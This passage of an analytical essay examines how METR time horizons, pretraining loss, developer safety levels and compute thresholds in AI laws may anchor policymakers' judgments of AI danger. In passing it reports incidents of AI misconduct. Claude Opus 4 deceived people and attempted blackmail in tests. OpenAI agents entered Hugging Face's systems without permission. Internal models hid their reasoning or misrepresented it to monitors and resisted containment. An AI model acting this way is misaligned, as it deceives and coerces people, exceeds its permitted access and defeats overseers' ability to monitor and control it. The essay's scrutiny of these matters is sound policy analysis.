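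METR soon re-estimated the horizon with more tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14. METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a new figure of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The estimate had risen by only 11%, but the interval was so much narrower that the correct weight rises from 0.56 to 0.78. Our reader, starting again from 2 hours, should now settle on 4.3 hours. (Counting both results would be a mistake, because they share most of their tasks.)

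The narrower interval therefore mattered more than the headline figure, which barely changed. It gave a careful reader reason to raise their estimate by an hour. Vivalt and Coville's experiment suggests that many officials would miss this, since its participants seemed to pay too little attention to margins of error.

### Why METR trusts the trend

Kwa defends the research by arguing that its most important result is how fast horizons grow, not the horizon of any one model. If the times recorded for humans were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would be the same. Kwa adds that the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors that are worse for longer tasks would not change the slope of the trend much.

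*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual models' horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress, which is a serious error in a claim about one model but a small one in a claim about a decade.

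The trend is less certain over short periods. METR's new tasks left the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days but shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, steepening the trend. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different range of difficulty. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Kwa passed on a colleague's warning that consistent errors in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

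METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 systems. They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Their model also predicted results they had held back better than METR's did.

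The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated an overall ability score for each system without converting it into time, and the rescaled scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. The chart may therefore measure ability on these tasks well, even where minutes are a misleading unit.

### A working week, with less judgment

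By the spring of 2026, the best models were almost too capable for METR's test to measure. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, it published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

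Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a pace that means a tenfold increase in a year. Most of the human times behind the new figures are estimates, so the working-week figure is based on fewer measurements than the earlier figure of 4 hours 49 minutes.

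How dramatic a doubling time of 3.6 months seems depends on the earlier figure it is compared with. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that horizons in the original chart doubled every four months, which makes the new result look like a continuation of the same trend. But in March 2025 METR reported a doubling time of about seven months, and compared with that, progress has become almost twice as fast.

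METR also added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff found none of them useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are only a few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

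The horizon therefore measures the part of AI research that is easiest to score. The ability to choose a promising question matters at least as much to someone worried about AI systems automating research, but no comparable number exists for it. People could easily treat a time horizon of a working week as a measure of both.

### Nine minutes at Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), published the day after METR's update, the author and investor Ramez Naam compared time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. Faisal gives the length of task that systems completed with 80% success as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam compared these figures with METR-style horizons for matching models, extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Those horizons were roughly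 nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

Naam is right that anyone who applies the extrapolated figures to everyday work will badly overestimate what the systems can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found the same kind of gap at Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the index. None of the six models tested on Epoch's real work, including the two with the highest index scores, met its standard for an employee. But Naam's title is too harsh on METR. Its staff had been warning about this difference for most of the year, and his ratios don't use METR's own measurements.

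The estimated horizon also depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, compared with 16 minutes at 80%. If a fifth of the tasks that staff assign are impossible, no system could reach 80% at any task length, much as broken tasks would rule out a 99% horizon. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his argument.

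A journalist could therefore report that OpenAI's systems in the autumn of 2026 had a time horizon of a working week, a few hours or a quarter of an hour, and defend each figure. If the first number people see pulls their later judgments toward it, the journalist's choice of figure could affect those judgments more than any improvement in METR's statistics.

### The chart in politics

Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development before the idea reached American front pages in the summer of 2026. They name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates it influenced. They also cite a comparison with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere that gave climate policy a common reference point. Unlike carbon dioxide concentration, which is a physical quantity, a time horizon depends on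 the choice of tasks, people and success rate.

METR itself has become a source for legislators. Its president, Chris Painter, testified on 30 September 2026 to a Senate subcommittee investigating attacks by AI agents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". His written testimony covers an incident in July, wider patterns in the risks from agents, and ways to anticipate the next incident.

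In the July incident, OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without permission. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes how the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, used the incident to ask why developers should not pay for the damage their systems cause. That argument doesn't require a capability score, and a vivid event may well do more than a chart to shape senators' sense of danger.

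Legislators can also encounter time horizons indirectly, through forecasts that use them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told the same hearing that AI companies had about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). His group also publishes a model of AI timelines that builds on the growth of horizons. Kwa warned that the model is extremely sensitive to how much faster than exponentially horizons are assumed to grow. Changing this assumption can move the forecast date for a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

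Kokotajlo offered the 50% figure as a personal guess, and he may have based it on much more than time horizons. But a senator who hears the forecast and then sees METR's chart could mistake them for independent evidence, even though the forecast partly depends on METR's data.

### Citation or anchoring

Politicians who cite the chart may simply have learned something from it. Determining whether it changed their views by the right amount requires evidence other than citations.

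The spread of an outdated figure is weak evidence of anchoring. In February 2026, METR announced a horizon of more than 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. It corrected a mistake in its method on 3 March, and two days later a METR staff member gave the figure as about 12 hours. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, still quoted the February announcement on 17 March. Thompson may simply have overlooked the correction, which would explain the old figure without anchoring. It would be anchoring if people who had seen the original figure and knew about the correction still gave higher estimates than people who had seen only the 12-hour figure.

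Anchoring shows more clearly in how readers respond to uncertainty. An anchored reader will shift their judgment toward the published time horizon about as much when its confidence interval is wide as when it is narrow. The shift will also be about as large when they are judging work unlike METR's tasks.

Researchers could also use METR's data to run a cheap experiment. Each model has a 50% horizon and a shorter 80% horizon, both taken from the same curve. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was a little under half an hour. Researchers could show every participant the whole curve for this model, with one of the two horizons, chosen at random, in large type. They would then ask how likely the model is to complete a typical three-hour task from METR's set, and how dangerous it would be with internet access.

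Both groups would have the same information, so learning could not explain a difference between their answers. Participants could also read the correct answer to the question about the three-hour task off the curve. Earlier research on anchors that measure something other than the quantity being judged suggests that the number in large type would have less effect on the answers about danger. If it had a large effect there too, many participants would probably be mistaking the hours a task takes a human for the hours a machine can work on its own.

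### When forecasters expect too little

Anchoring on a current score could also make people underestimate what comes next, if they adjust upwards too little. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that nearly all had been too low. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they were at 94% by September.

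A forecast by Ajeya Cotra of METR shows why such errors need not come from anchoring on the latest score. In January 2026, when the record was Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours, she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, although the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. November's horizon of a working week is close to her 80th percentile, though it is based on a different set of tasks.

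Cotra's forecast was almost five times the latest score, so the score itself is unlikely to have anchored it. She started from the long-run pace of a little less than two doublings a year and raised it only slightly in case progress had sped up. If an anchor made her forecast too low, it was the old growth rate, but relying on a six-year trend was also reasonable. Horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year if they double every seven months and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months, so even an unbiased forecaster who relied on the old trend would have been too low by a factor of three.

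Experts also had some evidence against a sudden change. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated in August that horizons were doubling about every 135 days, down from 185 days in 2024. But there had been no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly scaled up their training. As Mowshowitz notes, Greenblatt later expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026, well short of the rough doubling that METR later found at Anthropic.

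Todd's pattern has other possible causes. Superforecasters rely on base rates, and grand predictions about AI had often failed before. Company leaders could see unreleased models, which may have given them higher anchors, better information or both, and they also benefit from sounding optimistic. The number of failed forecasts also overstates the evidence, because they all covered the same 18 months and unexpectedly fast progress across the field could have made most of them wrong.

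The anchoring explanation can at least be tested. Researchers could give forecasters the same history of horizons and ask half of them whether next year's longest horizon will be above or below 50 hours, and the other half whether it will be above or below 1,000. If the two groups then gave similar forecasts, anchoring would be a poor explanation for the errors Todd found. A large gap would show that forecasters can be anchored, but not that current scores held down the forecasts in Todd's review.

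### Pretraining loss

Two days after METR's November update, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), a very different record of progress. It covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and reports how well the company's models predict OpenAI code they have never seen.

The usual measure is the loss. For each small piece of text, the model assigns a probability to the piece that actually comes next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. If perplexity falls to 1.8, the typical probability on the correct piece rises from 50% to about 56%.

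Loss avoids several of the horizon's problems. Nobody has to pay professionals to spend a week on a task, or guess how long they would have taken. Models also can't run out of hard tasks as they did with METR's, although the loss can't fall below a limit set by the inherent unpredictability of some text. But outsiders can't repeat a test that uses a company's private code. Predicting code is also even further from causing harm than completing a programming task is, and loss doesn't measure the effects of the later training that turns a text predictor into an agent.

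Most people don't know what a unit of loss means, so a loss figure should have little direct effect on their judgments of danger. A ratio is much easier to remember. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Earlier that month, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A legislator who hears "twice as fast" and then "seven times faster" could easily conclude that OpenAI is pulling far ahead, or that progress more than tripled in three weeks. But the first figure describes performance on well-specified tasks, the second describes the prediction of code, and nobody has established how to convert between them.

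## AI safety levels and legal thresholds in policy

Developers' safety levels and the thresholds in AI laws come with duties for companies, whereas a longer time horizon published by METR does not. These duties give policymakers practical reasons to repeat the levels and thresholds. An old number may therefore stay in use because it anchors people's judgments or just because it is convenient, and it is hard to tell which.

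### What ASL-3 has meant

Anthropic (2023) introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023, modelling them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. The ASLs originally classified AI systems. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered systems with early signs of dangerous abilities, which at the time included Claude. ASL-3 covered systems that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or that showed low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because it was too far from existing systems.

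Each level also came with safety measures, so the same label described both a model and the protection around it. Biologists use separate scales for these, with biosafety levels for laboratories and their precautions and risk groups for microbes.

Anthropic made a similar separation in October 2024, when it redefined "ASL" to mean a group of safeguards and introduced capability thresholds to describe models, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Under the 2023 policy, low-level autonomy was enough for ASL-3. In the revision, Anthropic decided that the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously, at the level it had first considered, should prompt only more tests and faster preparation, not ASL-3 safeguards. An unchanged model with that ability could therefore have dropped from ASL-3 to ASL-2 when the policy was revised.

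The next revision, in March 2025, dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Its models might cross a threshold for weapons long before one for research, or the other way round, and a single scale would hide the difference.

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped using AI safety levels to plan for future capabilities, having found that listing the controls in advance was "overly rigid". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a strong argument that its safeguards contain the risk. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for its current protections.

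Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic both promises a good argument and decides what counts as one. Outsiders lose a way to check the company, because an auditor can verify that it has carried out a fixed list of controls, even though the list may be the wrong one. Anthropic concedes part of the point in its policy, where it acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment and recommends that third parties eventually judge the arguments.

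### The activation of ASL-3

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had ruled out that any earlier model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model crossed the threshold, so it applied the protections as a provisional measure. The new restrictions on use were narrowly aimed at these weapons, and other safeguards covered most other kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed under ASL-2.

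Anthropic had changed the ASL-3 security standard only eight days earlier. Until then, the only insiders the standard did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones controlled by a state. From 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic reasoned that the main weapons threat came from many users getting past the model's safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few capable employees. This reasoning may well be sound, but anyone who had learned in March what ASL-3 protected against would have overestimated the protection in late May.

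Early news reports described the step differently. TIME reported in its headline that the new model had triggered stricter safeguards, which is close to what happened. Axios reported the next day that Anthropic considered the model so powerful that it had classified it as Level 3 on a four-point scale. Axios was using the label's 2023 meaning, which Anthropic had abandoned seven months earlier, and so presented a precaution as a finding. The article was mainly about tests in which the model deceived people and attempted blackmail. A reader could easily have concluded that "Level 3" was a judgment of that behaviour, which the new weapons restrictions were not designed to prevent.

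The older meaning appeared even in coverage of the revision that replaced it. *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*, an article on the small news site AI Productivity, describes the October 2024 changes but says that Anthropic "grades its models" on the ASL scale. These examples show that the mistake happens, but nobody appears to have counted how often reporters or officials make it.

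Mistaking an ASL label for a danger rating is partly harmless, because developers usually put stronger protections around models that worry them more, so "ASL-3" is some evidence about a model's abilities. The mistake does more harm when people compare systems. If a company ran two copies of the same model, one under ASL-2 and the other under ASL-3, the ASL-3 copy would be safer, but someone who read the label as a danger rating would choose the ASL-2 copy.

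None of this is clear evidence of anchoring. A reporter who learned the 2023 definition and missed the change has made a factual error, and learning about the change should correct it. It would be anchoring if reporters who knew the new definition still judged a model more dangerous after seeing "3" than after seeing a plain description of the same safeguards.

### Twice the rate of progress

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated research several times. It added the threshold in October 2024. In March 2025, it split the threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level AI research and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. In the February 2026 version, the working test was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Anthropic revised the test in April and again in July.

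Besides a model that could replace the whole research staff, the current policy counts a doubled pace of progress, but only under several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- That rate is also double the fastest the company has seen without such help, sustained over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more computing power.
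- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

"Double" has a less obvious meaning here than it seems to. In Anthropic's example, the computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which makes an effective increase of 3 × 3, or ninefold. Double that rate means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

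If the baseline is a ninefold increase in a year, someone who hears that progress has doubled might picture an 18-fold increase instead of an 81-fold one. The same arithmetic makes small differences in the rate look large. A 1.3-fold acceleration would give a 17-fold increase in a year, and a threefold acceleration would give a 729-fold one. METR would not have been surprised by either acceleration at Anthropic.

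Under the July revision, AI does not meet the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose progress without AI's help fell from ninefold a year to threefold, and AI brought it back to ninefold. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI (since 3 × 3 = 9), but no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because other causes could go on cancelling AI's contribution and the pace might never rise. The company wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and it concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

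That is a reasonable choice for a warning of runaway progress, but it would not suit a legislator who wanted to know how much a company depends on AI for its research, since the dependence in this example is very large.

The factor of two stayed the same through these changes. In February Anthropic compared progress with an average from 2018 to 2024, and by July with the fastest rate it had observed over an extended period without much AI help. It also switched from assessing what one model could do to assessing how fast its models were improving. The policy contains no calculation that justifies choosing 2 over 1.7 or 2.5. The first draft may have anchored the later ones, but a doubling is also easy to remember and explain, and people revising a rule usually leave alone the parts nobody has complained about.

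### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic made its decision in November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph in the company's filings. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold based on its expectations, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

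Companies have a good reason to act on expectations. Benchmark results measure models whose research is already finished, so a company that waits for them to show a doubling will always decide too late for the safety threshold to be much use as a warning.

Forecasts, however, are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish because of Anthropic's redactions. Whether the threshold had been crossed was a close question for months. METR thought the crossing could plausibly have happened earlier, but most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not happened by mid-July.

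The announcement should therefore change a reader's view of 2027 more than their view of the models already on sale, because it contains little new information about those models. The newest of them, Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing the research staff, according to its system card.

It is also unclear which duties follow. The policy describes what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold, including ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour. But some of the firmer commitments apply only to a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. For example, if Anthropic had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had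 contained the risk. A decision about the company's expected pace doesn't settle whether any particular model is in that class, so readers of the filing could agree that Anthropic had met the threshold but disagree about what it now has to do.

### High and Critical at OpenAI

The meaning of OpenAI's labels has also changed, in roughly the opposite direction. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI scored models before and after applying safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was Medium or lower, and continue developing one only if that score was High or lower.

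The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the Low and Medium levels and redefined High and Critical as capability thresholds, with a separate judgment about whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI can now release a High model if it has adequate safeguards. It did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In September 2026 it released Astra, which it had found to be Critical in cybersecurity.

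Astra's release may not have breached even the 2023 rules, because safeguards might have lowered Astra's score to Medium, but a person who remembered those rules could see it as a flagrant breach. Someone who first meets the word "Critical" on a product that millions of people use could just as easily decide that it means very little, and then fail to take it seriously on a model with weaker safeguards.

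Anthropic's "ASL-3" originally described both models and safeguards, but by 2025 it described only safeguards. Over the same period, OpenAI changed "High" from a score that could reflect safeguards to a measure of capability alone. These changes made the labels more precise, but they left neither company with a published label for how dangerous a model is with its safeguards in place, which is what legislators most want to know. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest, with phrases such as "very low".

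### 10^25 and 10^26

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common estimate is six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a small piece of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to:

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25

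With ten times as many parameters and the same data, it would come to 10^26.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category. The Commission can add models that fall below the threshold, or change the threshold.

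In the United States, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, then the leading model, was trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations. The American threshold was therefore about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute, while the European threshold was below that estimate.

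| Measure | Compute figure | Further condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden executive order, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, political agreement in December 2023 | 10^25 | Commission can also add smaller models | In force |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Governor vetoed it |
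| US export rule on model weights, January 2025 | 10^26 | Covered unpublished weights | Government announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 | Computing cost above $100 million | Governor signed an agreed revision |

The American drafters clearly copied from one another. Biden's order, SB 1047 and SB 53 all refer to "integer or floating-point operations", an odd phrase to arrive at independently, and the RAISE Act uses nearly the same words. The order collected information, the export rule restricted where a model's files could go, and SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent disasters. It is very unlikely that such different purposes each called for the same compute threshold.

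The later state bills copied the order's general compute figure but left out the lower one for biological models, which was the only number in the order tied to a particular kind of harm. Their drafters controlled how many companies the law would reach by adding tests of cost or revenue rather than changing the compute figure.

### A chart that joined both kinds of number

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, paired safety levels with compute thresholds in a 2023 chart of proposed rules. The institute set a "hardware trigger" of 10^26 operations for ASL-3 and 10^27 for ASL-4, next to descriptions of what systems at each level could do. It credited Anthropic for the classification of levels 1 to 3.

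Anthropic's announcement had no such compute figures. It also left ASL-4 undefined, whereas the chart reserves that level for systems that could lead to AI that matches human experts in all economically valuable mental work. The institute also added legal duties. A national authority would have to approve a safety plan before a company trained an ASL-3 system, and at ASL-4 an international agency would have to certify a mathematical proof that the model was safe.

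The institute was open about its additions, and advocates are entitled to build on a company's scheme. Anthropic had not found that major harm begins when compute reaches about 10^26, but a legislator could naturally have concluded that it had, because the finished chart put "potential for major harm" in the same row as that figure, with Anthropic's name over the column. Nothing shows that later bills took their figure from this chart instead of from Biden's order.

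### Copying without anchoring

A drafter can copy a number without being anchored by it. Anchoring occurs when seeing the figure 10^26 shifts a drafter's estimate of how much compute makes a model dangerous by more than it should. A drafter who has no opinion on that question and copies the figure because everyone else uses it is following a convention, much as bond investors sometimes follow ratings they don't believe.

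There is a strong practical case for basing legal thresholds on training compute. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it begins, but can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists. The compute figure is hard to dispute afterwards, and the threshold spares small companies and most universities. If every state uses the same threshold, a developer needs to do the calculation only once. The alternative is to write capability thresholds into law, but few legislatures could revise them as quickly as Anthropic has. It needed three wordings between February and July 2026 to define a single capability threshold for its own use.

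The same groups also worked on several of these laws. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Groups that have persuaded one state to adopt a definition have good reason to propose it in the next, regardless of whether they think its numerical threshold is right.

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold seems unlikely to have anchored his view of the danger, since he had publicly explained why it was a poor guide. He more probably accepted it as a workable boundary for a law that imposes lighter duties.

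The European negotiators' choice of threshold is further evidence against a strong anchoring effect. They reached their agreement about six weeks after Biden's order, when the American figure of 10^26 was well known, and evidently felt free to settle on a tenth of it. This doesn't rule out anchoring, because they might have chosen an even lower threshold if they had never seen the American one.

The best evidence for anchoring is that the American threshold has stayed the same while the capability achievable with that much compute has grown. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, after three years a developer needs a 27th of the compute to reach the same capability. A model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would have needed about 3.7 × 10^24 in October 2026, little more than a third of the European threshold. Drafters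 who cared about a fixed level of capability should have lowered the American threshold repeatedly.

The drafters may instead have wanted the law to cover only the leading developers. In that case the threshold should rise over time, because those developers use more compute every year. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold and growth at the frontier is a reason to raise it, so a drafter could leave it at 10^26 without having thought about either. California requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions in SB 53. If the agency examines the evidence and proposes another figure, 10^26 was probably a placeholder. If it keeps 10^26 without giving a reason, anchoring becomes a more plausible explanation, although inertia would produce the same result.

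The records so far support the claim that legislators copied one another's number, but not that the number distorted anyone's estimate of the danger. To show such distortion, researchers would need notes or interviews from the drafting that show what figure each person would have proposed before seeing the order.

### Six weeks in November

Some of the largest decisions about AI danger have followed from a model crossing a published threshold, but others have not, which suggests that tiers don't dominate these decisions. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, although no tier prescribed the delay. His main stated reasons were securing the model's weights (the files that would let a thief run it) and improving its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz,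 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the start moved from November to January, that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

Anthropic's policy mentions neither a six-week period nor a score that the model must reach before training can begin. In April 2026, the company had amended the policy to clarify that it may consider pausing even when none of its commitments about competitors applies. Its leaders seem to have reviewed their own security and decided that they needed more time.

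The case is harder to interpret than it looks, because Anthropic had announced only three weeks earlier that it had met the threshold for automated research. Its plans for that threshold emphasise security and alignment, the two goals Amodei gave for the delay. The threshold may have focused the company's attention on those goals, or the same worries may have led to both decisions. Either way, the tier did not automatically force the delay, as a downgrade to junk forces a sale when a rule bars an insurer from holding the bond.

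Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Without that comparison, many readers would have thought it short. He has also ruled out a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", so he had reason to present a modest delay as a serious one.

Like "ASL-3", the six-week figure spread without its definition. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described it as a delay in the model's release. In Amodei's essay, the six weeks applied only to pretraining. The pause in general releases was a separate measure, and so was a limit on the internal use of another model while Anthropic strengthened its monitoring. A reader of Johnson's account would picture a finished and dangerous model six weeks from public release, but the six weeks concerned a model that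 did not yet exist.

On the same day, Amodei said that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. He called the period experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. If a bill in the next Congress contains a 14-day waiting period, its drafters may have adopted Anthropic's figure without considering alternatives such as 7 or 60 days.

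He also described two ways the government could slow development. It could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or block them from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. According to Johnson, Amodei is more enthusiastic about the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer, and he suggested that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted. This would give legal force to thresholds like those developers now write for themselves, including anything arbitrary in them.

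### What employees fear

A week before the delay, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills's sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

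In describing their alarm, these people pointed to what they had seen models do, including problems, such as hidden reasoning, that capability tiers don't cover. Direct experience apparently moved the people closest to the systems more than any official category did, which suggests that tiers don't anchor everyone equally.

The report is still limited evidence. The more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills were not a random sample, and some were outside the companies. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Frightened people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. Insiders also have their own anchors, such as internal test scores and colleagues' estimates of the chance of disaster, which outsiders never see.

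An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. The companies did not cite a tier either.

Mowshowitz expects developers to depart from their thresholds in both directions. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he predicts that the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model stays below the threshold but obviously poses the kind of risk it was meant to catch, he expects the company to treat the model as though it had crossed. The record fits these predictions fairly well. Anthropic relaxed its rule on autonomous replication in October 2024 after deciding that the ability was less worrying than it had thought, and it activated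 ASL-3 in May 2025 without establishing that the model required it. OpenAI tightened its security around Astra before it had concluded that the model was Critical.

On this evidence, the people who write the tiers are not very tightly bound by them. Outsiders are in a worse position, because they see the label without the facts they would need to judge when to discount it. Mowshowitz would still like companies to honour a threshold even when they believe a crossing shouldn't count. That would sometimes mean burdensome precautions for a harmless model, but if a company makes an exception whenever it thinks one is justified, the threshold doesn't protect the public when the company is wrong.

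## Ways of publishing results that reduce anchoring

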